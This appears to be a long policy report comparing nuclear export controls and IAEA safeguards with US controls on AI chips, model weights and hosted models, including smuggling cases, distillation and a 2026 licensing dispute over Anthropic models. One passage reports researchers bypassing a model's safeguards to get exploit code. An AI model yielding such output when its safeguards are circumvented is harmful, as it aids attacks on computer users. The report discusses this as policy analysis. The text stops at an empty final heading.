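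Soviet nuclear aid to China went much further than the aid the United States gave its own recipients. China received a research reactor and a cyclotron (a type of particle accelerator), which both started up near Beijing in 1958. Under a secret agreement of October 1957, Moscow also promised a sample atomic bomb and the technical data to make one. Historians often link this promise to Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's need for Mao Zedong's support after surviving an attempt to remove him that June. China could bargain with its political support, even though it had no rival American offer.

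In June 1959 the Soviet Union refused to deliver the bomb, and in the summer of 1960 it withdrew its experts. By then it had supplied much of the equipment for a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. Chinese engineers finished the plant themselves, and its uranium went into China's first bomb, tested in October 1964. The withdrawal probably delayed China's program, but China had already received the most useful help.

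Moscow became a much stricter supplier afterwards. It generally required countries that bought its power reactors to return the used fuel, so they could not keep the plutonium in it. Many of America's partners faced weaker rules in practice. A supplier that has helped arm a future rival has reason to impose conditions regardless of what its competitors do.

### French and West German sales in the 1970s

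By the 1970s, the United States was competing with its own allies to sell power reactors abroad. American companies had dominated the market, and French and West German manufacturers needed foreign orders. They could win orders by offering, along with the reactors, the enrichment and reprocessing technology that the United States would not sell.

Brazil made the largest such purchase. Westinghouse, an American company, was already building Brazil's first power reactor. But in 1974 the AEC stopped accepting new orders for enriched fuel and made some existing orders conditional, including Brazil's. This made Brazil doubt that it could rely on American supply. In June 1975 it signed an agreement with West Germany for up to eight reactors, an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant. The two countries accepted IAEA safeguards on everything West Germany supplied. But Brazil had not joined the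 Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it could build other plants without inspection, and its navy later ran a secret enrichment programme.

The deal delivered far less than it promised. West Germany's enrichment method, which separated uranium by blowing gas through curved nozzles, never reached commercial production in Brazil, and only one of the eight reactors has started up. Brazil did not build a bomb, but the sale still damaged American policy because it showed other buyers that they might get elsewhere what Washington refused to sell.

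France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, again under safeguards. American pressure ended the South Korean sale in 1976. That year Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, offered Pakistan combat aircraft if it gave up its plant, and Pakistan refused. France withdrew from the Pakistani sale in 1978, after Pakistan had received many of the plant's drawings. The United States had to put pressure on the supplier as well as the buyer, which is possible with an ally but much harder with a rival.

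### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

India's 1974 nuclear test persuaded the main exporters that undercutting each other was hurting them all. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting privately in London as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A separate group could bind France, which did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. France announced in December 1976 that it would sell no more reprocessing plants, and West Germany followed in June 1977.

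The guidelines that the group published in 1978 raised the minimum terms for everyone (C in the formula). Members would sell listed items only if the recipient accepted safeguards on them, protected them physically and promised not to use them for any nuclear explosive. The word "any" ruled out India's argument about "peaceful" explosions. Recipients also had to get similar promises from anyone they passed the items on to.

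The group only partly closed the gap. It has no treaty or inspectors of its own, and each government applies the guidelines to its own exporters. In the 1970s France and West Germany resisted a rule that buyers must accept safeguards on all their nuclear work, and the group adopted it only in 1992. The group also added rules on dual-use goods that year, after inspectors discovered how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for its weapons programme.

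China did not join the Nuclear Suppliers Group until 2004, and before then it helped Pakistan's weapons programme. A. Q. Khan's network sold centrifuges without any government's permission. In 2008, at the United States' urging, the group exempted India from its 1992 rule requiring customers to accept international safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. China has since built reactors for Pakistan that other members consider a breach of the group's guidelines. Members may set aside the shared conditions when they want an important customer badly enough.

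### What an AI suppliers' group would need

A comparable group for AI would have to include both the United States and China. It would also need Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make the most advanced chips, their memory or the machines that produce them. The table compares the main nuclear guidelines with possible AI versions.

| Nuclear guideline | AI version | Main difficulty |
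|---|---|---|
| List of controlled materials and equipment | Advanced chips, chip-making machines, rented computing power, and weights above an agreed level of capability | Capabilities change within months |
| Promise not to make nuclear explosives | Promise to avoid named uses, such as attacks on power grids | Suppliers cannot see most uses |
| Safeguards on supplied items | Records and inspections at large data centres | No international inspectorate exists |
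| Conditions on passing items on | The same conditions for chips and unpublished weights | Software is easy to copy secretly |
| No controls on public information | Rules on which weights a company may publish | Limits a form of sharing that poorer countries use |

The last row matters most. The nuclear guidelines exempt technology already in the public domain, which was reasonable because no one can enrich uranium with a published paper alone. An AI agreement that copied this exemption would not cover any open-weight model. Without the exemption, members would have to test models before release and agree on a level of danger above which no company could publish the weights. Suppliers that kept dangerous weights private would gain nothing if another member's companies published similar ones three months later.

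The United States and China may be able to agree to restrict the release of model weights, because a model that can attack a widely used browser threatens users in both countries. The Soviet Union cooperated with the United States on nuclear exports during the Cold War for much the same reason. But China would give up more than the United States in such a deal, since open models are its strongest AI export. It would probably want something in return, most likely easier access to chips.

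### Development aid or a bid for dependence

Wang and Jiang, researchers at Fudan University, present the Chinese plan as an answer to a real imbalance, in which a few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data and models while developing countries lack infrastructure and money. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing of the WAICO agreement and told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Xinhua is a Chinese state agency and had a strong incentive to choose favourable quotations.

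Other accounts emphasize China's rivalry with the United States. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, says WAICO shows Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards and infrastructure. Quartz (2026) describes Xi as presenting Beijing as an alternative to Washington. An analyst at the conference told Fortune that China "will not let America be the monopoly of AI technology".

Both descriptions could be true, and we can't tell from speeches which motive is stronger. A more useful test is whether the recipient could carry on if the supplier stopped helping. By that test, open weights are close to aid, because the recipient keeps them, can alter them and can run them on another country's chips. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China, and DeepSeek could not prevent it.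 Training people also provides lasting help. Huawei's data centres leave recipients more dependent, because they need the company's parts, software and engineers, and some come with Chinese loans. WAICO's work on technical standards could also increase dependence if it made Chinese equipment easier to connect and other equipment harder.

American policy gets mixed results too. The technology corps would leave skills behind, and the rules on national champions let a partner develop its own models. American chips keep working without the supplier, although a buyer needs permission to get more. But hosted models create more dependence than anything else either country offers, as foreign customers learned when Washington suspended access in June 2026. A poor country that fears being cut off therefore has good reason to prefer a downloaded Chinese model to a hosted American one. The export programme's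 rules also list preserving American leadership as a goal, so American officials can hardly object to China's motives on principle.

### Adoption and influence

Download counts show that people use Chinese models, but not that China has gained influence, which would mean that a government did something it would otherwise not have done. A start-up in Nairobi can build a product on Qwen without affecting how Kenya votes at the United Nations. Most of the counts also do not show which country the users are in.

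WAICO's membership is not much better as evidence that countries are changing sides. Russia, Belarus and Cuba were close to Beijing long before the organisation existed, just as many recipients of American reactors were already allies. Xi also mentions a UN resolution on AI capacity-building that China promoted, but the General Assembly adopted it by consensus, with the United States taking part, so it does not show any country moving towards China.

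Better evidence would come from choices that have a downside for the government making them, such as adopting a Chinese technical standard when its existing equipment follows another, or rejecting an American security condition and naming the Chinese offer as the reason. Malaysia's reversal over Huawei chips is one of the few public cases that resembles this, and it suggests American influence. But outsiders do not know what American officials told the Malaysian government, or whether the deputy minister had spoken too soon.

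## Checking use after delivery

A supplier that persuades a buyer to accept conditions still has to check whether the buyer follows them. The IAEA does most of this checking for nuclear technology. Its inspectors count, weigh and seal the material a country has declared. For exported AI chips, American officials rely on licence files, the seller's enquiries and occasional visits. From these, officials can sometimes tell where a chip is, but not what it is computing.

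### How inspectors check a nuclear plant

The IAEA calls its checks safeguards. They start with a declaration, in which a country gives the agency the design of each plant and a list of the nuclear material inside. The country then reports every delivery, shipment and known loss. Inspectors use these reports to keep an account, much as an auditor does for a warehouse:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

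At most power stations, the difference between the nuclear material recorded and the material found on site should be zero, because fuel arrives in large assemblies with serial numbers. Plants that process liquids and powders rarely reach zero, since some material sticks to the pipes and every instrument has some error.

The inspectors also measure the material itself. They weigh cylinders of uranium, estimate its enrichment from the gamma rays it gives off, and send samples to a laboratory near Vienna. Used fuel in a storage pond produces a faint glow, so an inspector with the right viewer can tell it from a dummy.

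Seals and cameras cover the time between inspectors' visits. If a seal is broken or footage is missing, inspectors have to measure the material again, though neither proves that anyone took any. They visit more often where the material is closer to being usable in a bomb. The agency's traditional goal is to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" within a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for used fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

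The International Atomic Energy Agency reports its conclusions to its board of governors, which can refer a country to the UN Security Council. Inspectors can make it likely that other governments will learn of a diversion of nuclear material in time to act, but they have no power to stop one.

Material accounting works much better at some plants than at others. Suppose a large reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its yearly account has an error of 1 per cent, or 80 kilograms, which is ten significant quantities. For inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the loss has to be about 3.3 times the error, or 264 kilograms. Cameras and more frequent accounts help inspectors detect smaller losses, but they do not fully solve the problem.

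### From supplier checks to the agency's system

The United States did its own checking under the early research agreements, and India inspected itself at CIRUS, the reactor Canada supplied. The International Atomic Energy Agency's first safeguards rules, from 1961, applied only to reactors below 100 megawatts. The agency extended them to larger reactors in 1964, revised the system in 1965, and added reprocessing plants in 1966 and fuel factories in 1968. But the rules still covered only the items a government had agreed to submit, so a country could run an inspected reactor beside an uninspected one.

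The Non-Proliferation Treaty led to a broader standard agreement in the early 1970s, which covered all the nuclear material in a member's peaceful programme. In practice, inspectors went to agreed points in the plants that the country had declared. They could confirm that declared material was still there, but they had few ways of finding material or plants that a government had not declared.

### Iraq in 1991

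Iraq joined the treaty in 1969. Inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found all the declared reactor fuel in place. They did so again in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq. They found a large secret enrichment programme, part of it at Tuwaitha, in buildings that earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter. They also learned of a crash plan, interrupted by the war, to take the highly enriched uranium out of the inspected fuel and make a bomb before the next visits could expose it.

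The earlier counts of declared fuel were correct, but they revealed very little about what Iraq was doing, because its main weapons effort did not depend on that fuel.

### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1997 the agency approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that expands what a country declares and where inspectors can go. The country also reports its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, its exports of specialised equipment and relevant research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to see any building on a nuclear site, with as little as two hours' notice if they are already there. At other locations they normally give 24 hours' notice.

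Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and look for microscopic particles of uranium. In 2003 such swabs revealed highly enriched uranium in Iran, which said it had made none. Much of it turned out to have come from Pakistan on second-hand centrifuge parts. The swabs had revealed that Iran secretly bought the parts, but not that it secretly produced highly enriched uranium, as some governments suspected.

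More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but a government can still stop cooperating. Iran, which had applied the protocol voluntarily, stopped doing so in 2021. Inspectors lost access to its main enrichment sites after the attacks of June 2025, and five months later the agency still could not verify what had happened to Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

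### Present checks on exported chips

American checks on chips begin with a licence, which exporters need to send advanced chips to China. They also need one to supply any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, even if the chips go somewhere else, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated in guidance in May. Since October 2024, foreign data centres have been able to apply for approval in advance. Approved sites must meet physical and computer-security standards, and exporters can supply them without a separate licence for each shipment.

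Sellers must find out who the customer is, who owns it and where the equipment will go. American export law can treat a seller who ignored obvious warning signs as having known about a diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) placed similar duties on the factories that make and package chips. Without those duties, a restricted company could have its design manufactured abroad under another firm's name.

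Officials can visit a buyer before they approve a licence, or afterwards to see whether the goods arrived, but they usually need the host government's cooperation. Fortune (2025) reported that the US government wanted Malaysia to make sure servers reached the data centres they were meant for. Companies also do some checking. According to a press report cited by Fortune (2025), Nvidia asked the server makers Dell and Super Micro to audit customers in Southeast Asia and verify that they still had the servers they had bought.

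The security terms in deals such as Qatar's could give the supplier much better records than a single visit would, if the operator keeps logs honestly and lets American officials read them.

### Proving where a chip is

For the location checks proposed in the Chip Security Act, a trusted server could send a coded question to the chip and time its reply. The chip answers using a secret key that only it holds. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signal gets there and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in mainland China.

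A smuggler can delay a chip's reply, but that only makes the chip look further away. A chip that hasn't been moved can also fail the check. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, so a server in Singapore would wait around 14 milliseconds for a reply from a chip in Bangkok, and the supplier would need trusted servers in several countries. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could also answer from another machine.

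Such a check would have helped against most of the smuggling that prosecutors describe. It would not help if a chip stayed in its registered data centre and a forbidden customer used it over the internet.

### Diversion cases and how firmly established they are

Some of the amounts in public reports of chip smuggling are well established, while others have barely been tested. One well-established amount comes from the case of a Texas company and its owner, who pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. The scheme exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

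In a larger case that has yet to come to trial, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges in March 2026 against three people, two of whom worked for an American server manufacturer (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). According to the indictment, they had an unnamed company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for itself, and a shipping firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks in spring 2025. If each chip, with its share of the server, cost $40,000, the $510 million would cover nearly 13,000 chips.

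Prosecutors also say the defendants tried to fool inspectors by setting out thousands of non-working replicas in rented warehouses where the real servers were supposed to be. Surveillance cameras recorded two people using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers as they prepared some of the replicas for a visit by Commerce Department officials.

Inspectors could detect dummy servers by switching on a random sample. If 5 per cent of a large stock were dummies, testing 60 machines would find at least one about 95 per cent of the time. If all were dummies, one test would be enough. Nuclear inspectors sample in a similar way, and they measure the items they choose rather than rely on labels, which can be false.

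Singapore has brought a separate fraud case over servers worth about $390 million. Fortune reported that the case began with an anonymous tip, and Singapore described it as independent of American export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* also reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 allegedly smuggled servers.

| Case | Amount | Standing |
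|---|---|---|
| Texas company and its owner | At least $160 million of chips exported or attempted | Proved by guilty pleas |
| Servers ordered through a Southeast Asian company | At least $510 million diverted in a few weeks | Charged, not proved |
| Singapore fraud case | About $390 million of servers | Charged, with any link to China unproved |
| Chinese national | 917 servers | Charged, not proved |
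| Megaspeed | About $2 billion of chips bought | Diversion alleged, company not charged |

These amounts should not be added together. They measure different things, and some of the cases may involve the same servers.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company based in Singapore, was among Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* describes a New York Times investigation that found Megaspeed had spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors. The newspaper alleged that Megaspeed had made the processors available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. The $2 billion is what Megaspeed spent, so the value of any diverted processors could be much smaller.

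According to Tom's Hardware, one reason for suspicion was that American officials noticed the company had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold. This check resembles nuclear material accounting. Such comparisons are possible because a site's power supply limits how many chips it can run. At 2 kilowatts for each chip, a 100-megawatt site can run at most 50,000. An importer that has bought 100,000 should be able to show where the rest are. They might be in storage or in an undisclosed building, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate and not proof of smuggling.

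American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and carried out an in-person check with local police in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police had found no offence but that investigations were continuing. Megaspeed says it cooperated with the inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to run a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

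On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the case they had opened in March. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao used front companies to order servers for Megaspeed and customers in China. Prosecutors say some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of Shao's companies allegedly develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. The new indictment charges three people but not Megaspeed. One defendant is awaiting trial, and the other two, including Shao, are fugitives.

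Eighteen months passed between the visit to Megaspeed and these charges. Some delay is natural, because a criminal case needs much stronger evidence than an inspector's warning does. But the IAEA aims to give warning within a month for the most dangerous material. Any chips that reached China in 2025 could have trained several models by the time prosecutors named Megaspeed.

### The rule of November 2026

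Until recently, a Chinese company could legally use advanced American chips by renting them. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Commerce Department decided in 2009 that export rules did not cover computing power provided through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore serve customers to whom an American exporter could not ship the same chips.

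On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security filed an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the public comment period ends. It came into force three days later. According to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

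The first part of the rule applies to data centres "wherever located". A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the site will provide significant computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the data centres as being in the embargoed countries.

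The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide applications case by case. The rule also covers chips already abroad, because an operator that later starts serving such customers on a large scale needs a licence too. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future supplies. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media use to choose what to show people.

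A "significant" amount means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so the threshold equals 750 such chips. At 40 per cent of top speed, 750 chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, but only about four days to thoroughly adapt an existing model using 10^23 operations.

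The threshold makes it hard to train a leading model on rented American chips but still allows the smaller jobs that a military laboratory might want to run. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading one large job across several connected sites.

The second part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements. This favours American cloud firms over local ones, though it has a practical reason, since Washington can more easily demand records from an American parent. American operators are still subject to the separate control on serving companies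 from embargoed countries.

Both parts depend on knowing who the customer really is. The rule requires data centres to look for direct and indirect ownership, but a front company can hide behind several others, as prosecutors say happened with server orders. The new controls are only weeks old, so there is no record yet of how well operators comply.

### Distillation

A company can also copy some of a model's abilities without receiving a chip or the weights. In a process called distillation, it sends the model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The new model usually does not match the original in everything, and the company still needs computing power and a reasonably good model to start from. But the answers can teach the new model skills, such as how to work through a programming problem, that would otherwise take much more effort to develop.

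Distillation is common and legal in itself. Developers use it on their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competitors, so the dispute is mostly about contracts and about customers who hide who they are.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique during talks that July. This defence answers complaints about the method, but not complaints about false accounts or broken contracts.

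An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up so much, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Nobody outside the companies can easily separate its effect from that of better engineering, more chips or published research.

A host can look for distillation in its own records, but careful copying is hard to detect. If a company collects 10 million answers through 20,000 accounts over 100 days, it sends only five questions a day from each account, far fewer than many ordinary users send. To catch the copying, the host has to notice that the accounts share payment details, timing or subject matter. Strict limits on every account would inconvenience honest customers and might barely slow the copying.

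Hosted access gives the supplier more control than any other form of sharing, but it can help a customer build a replacement for the model. The accounting used for nuclear material would not catch this kind of loss, because the original model stays where it was. The closest comparison is with a foreign student who learns to operate a reactor and goes home.

### Which nuclear checks have an AI counterpart

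Some of the routine for nuclear checks could work for chips with fairly modest changes. The table lists its steps beside the closest equivalents that American officials and companies have now.

| Nuclear step | Nearest AI counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Declared inventory | Sales records, licence files and serial numbers | A regular declaration of all advanced chips in a country |
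| Measurement | Counting and testing servers, checking electricity use | A reliable way to see what the chips compute |
| Seals and cameras | Data-centre security logs and proposed location checks | Common rules and routine outside access |
| Inspection | Commerce Department visits and company audits | Regular visits by an international body |
| Report | Company audits, blacklists and prosecutions | A regular conclusion for each country |

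The first step, keeping a register, would probably be the easiest to copy. Advanced chips come from a few manufacturers, carry serial numbers and need a great deal of electricity, so a government could keep a full register of declared chips if it wanted to. But the register would miss smuggled chips that were never declared, just as inspectors in Iraq missed undeclared nuclear work. An AI version of the Additional Protocol would therefore need to give inspectors records from chip factories and power companies, and the right to visit undeclared sites.

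Measurement is much harder once the chips are in place. An inspector could learn from power use and network traffic that thousands of chips were working together, which might reveal a large training run. But they would not show whether a smaller job was adapting a model for a hospital or an army. AI has no equivalent of weapons-grade material, so even an inspector who could see the job might not know how to classify it. Inspecting the job would also expose customers' data and trade secrets, which operators have good reason to protect.

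The IAEA publishes conclusions about countries where it found nothing wrong, as well as those where it found problems. Chips have no equivalent report, so the public mostly hears about failures that came to light because somebody left a tip, filmed a warehouse or noticed too many imports. Smuggling figures and other counts of known cases therefore understate the total, probably most of all for small shipments, rented computing power and distillation, which leave less evidence for investigators. A country may have no reported diversion because its data centres are careful or because nobody has inspected them.

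## When the supplier cuts off supply

A supplier that catches a recipient breaking the terms can protest, prosecute the companies involved or stop supplying. Cutting off supply is usually the harshest response, but it hurts only a recipient that still depends on the supplier, and it gives every recipient a reason to depend on the supplier less. The United States faced this problem with reactor fuel in the 1970s and with AI models in June 2026.

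### The closed order book of 1974

Outside the communist countries, most power reactors that needed enriched uranium got it from three American government plants, in Tennessee, Kentucky and Ohio, until the mid-1970s. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission began requiring customers to sign long contracts, commit themselves years before the first delivery and pay part of the price in advance. Utilities rushed to order, and by mid-1974 they had booked everything the plants could produce. The commission stopped signing new contracts and told some foreign customers that orders it had already accepted were conditional.

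The commission closed its order book because the Nixon and Ford administrations wanted private companies to build the next enrichment plant, and no company had done so. Arms control had little to do with it. The closure came only months after the Arab oil embargo had persuaded many governments to build reactors. Those governments had just decided to depend less on imported oil, and Washington's reasons mattered less to them than the fact that it had acted alone.

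### New terms for old partners

Congress then changed the terms for existing customers too. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed in March 1978, required most recipients to accept international safeguards within two years on all their nuclear work, including plants the United States had not supplied. It also required the president to renegotiate agreements already in force.

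The United States also cut off allies. The European Community at first refused to reopen its agreement with the United States, and American fuel exports to it stopped for a few months in 1978, until it agreed to talks. Presidents then renewed a temporary exemption every year until a new agreement took effect in 1996.

India had more to lose. General Electric had built the two reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, under a 1963 agreement that was meant to last 30 years. The United States promised to supply the station's enriched fuel, and India promised to use only that fuel and to accept safeguards on the station. India had never agreed to safeguards on all its other nuclear facilities, and it was not going to accept them after its 1974 nuclear test.

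The American government was divided over the exports for the next few years. In April 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses exports, split evenly over a fuel shipment, and Carter approved it by executive order. In May 1980 the commissioners unanimously refused two more shipments, about 38 tons in total, and Carter overruled them. Congress could have blocked the fuel if both houses had voted against it. The House did, by 298 to 98, but the Senate supported Carter by 48 to 46.

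Carter defended sending the fuel partly by pointing to what India might do without it. Indian officials argued that if the United States broke its promise to supply Tarapur, India's own promises would lapse too, and India could then end the safeguards on the station and reprocess its used fuel without anyone's permission. The fuel was supposed to give Washington leverage over India, but the possible loss of safeguards gave India leverage too. Carter also did not want to alienate India after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

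President Ronald Reagan and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi settled the dispute in July 1982 by letting France supply the fuel, with the safeguards on Tarapur unchanged. India never accepted the wider safeguards that the 1978 Act required. When French supply ended in 1993, India bought fuel from China and later from Russia.

By cutting off India, the United States lost a customer and a good deal of trust, and gained no new commitment. Threats to cut off supply had worked on Taiwan and South Korea, which relied on American military protection.

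### How much enrichment the cut-offs caused

Several of the largest enrichment projects began before these events, so the events cannot fully explain the spread of enrichment plants. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the treaty behind Urenco, their joint enrichment company, in 1970. France and its partners founded a rival, Eurodif, in 1973. South Africa announced its own enrichment process in 1970, and Japan was already developing centrifuges. Pakistan's enrichment programme came after 1974, but Pakistan wanted a bomb and would have needed the plant however reliable American fuel had been.

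The American refusal to take new enrichment orders mostly helped European plants find customers. A utility that could not get an American contract could sign with Urenco or Eurodif, or with the Soviet Union, which had begun selling enrichment to western Europe. By the 1980s the United States had lost a large part of a market it had once almost monopolized.

Argentina is probably the clearest case of a country that responded by building its own enrichment plant. After the United States stopped supplying enriched uranium for Argentina's research reactors in 1978, Argentina began building the plant in secret at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. When it revealed the plant in 1983, officials cited the American cut-off. But the military government also had a rivalry with Brazil and wanted to master the technology, so the cut-off may have served partly as a justification. Brazil's turn to West Germany raises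 a similar question about motive, since doubts about American supply do not explain why its navy later enriched uranium in secret.

Iran learned the same lesson from a different supplier. Under the Shah, it bought a 10 per cent share in Eurodif and lent the project $1 billion. The revolutionary government stopped paying in 1979 and later asked for its share of the uranium, but did not get it. Iranian officials have cited this ever since as a reason to enrich at home. The grievance is real, though a country that wanted the option of a weapon would cite it anyway.

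Most customers did not build their own enrichment plants, because a plant costs a great deal and switching to another available supplier was much easier.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It released Fable to the general public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems.

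Three days later, on a Friday evening, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required a licence before any export of either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. The requirement applied equally to Britain, Canada, Japan and China, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

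Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's review of the episode, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The letter's stated reason was that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to find software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

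The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do the same. Every model it tested, including China's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit code. If that is right, the order stopped allies from using Fable but did not prevent anyone from getting the disputed ability.

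On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations, so the trusted partners did not yet include allied governments. Canada's cyber defence agency had been using Anthropic's most advanced model before the shutdown.

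Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June in return for Anthropic's promise to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Fable returned the next day, but Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos to its foreign partners. Spencer Fane points out that the withdrawal letter lets the department reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change, and sets no criteria, notice period or right of appeal.

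### Whether a prompt is an export

The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it needs a licence, effective immediately, for something it could previously export freely. The US government had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told Congress in July that the letters, unlike licence decisions, do not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026).

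The letter cited two legal powers. The first lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence where goods might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies. But it found no precedent for using the second power, which is tied to countries such as China and Russia, to control exports to all foreigners.

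A more basic objection is that nothing may have been exported. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who types a question and reads the reply never sees the model's weights or code, so the company has not released the technology. The government could answer that customers can copy much of a model through distillation. The essay replies that engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the finished software, yet giving that software to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export under the export rules.

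Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is less dismissive. A model's weights are the easiest part to control legally, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees, not customers. The government could instead argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which the two sides disputed.

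On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick for the evidence. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether the department had skipped a required public notice and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later, leaving the legal question unsettled.

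The unsettled law is part of the problem for foreign governments, because they cannot plan around a rule if American lawyers cannot agree on whether it exists.

### What allies said and did

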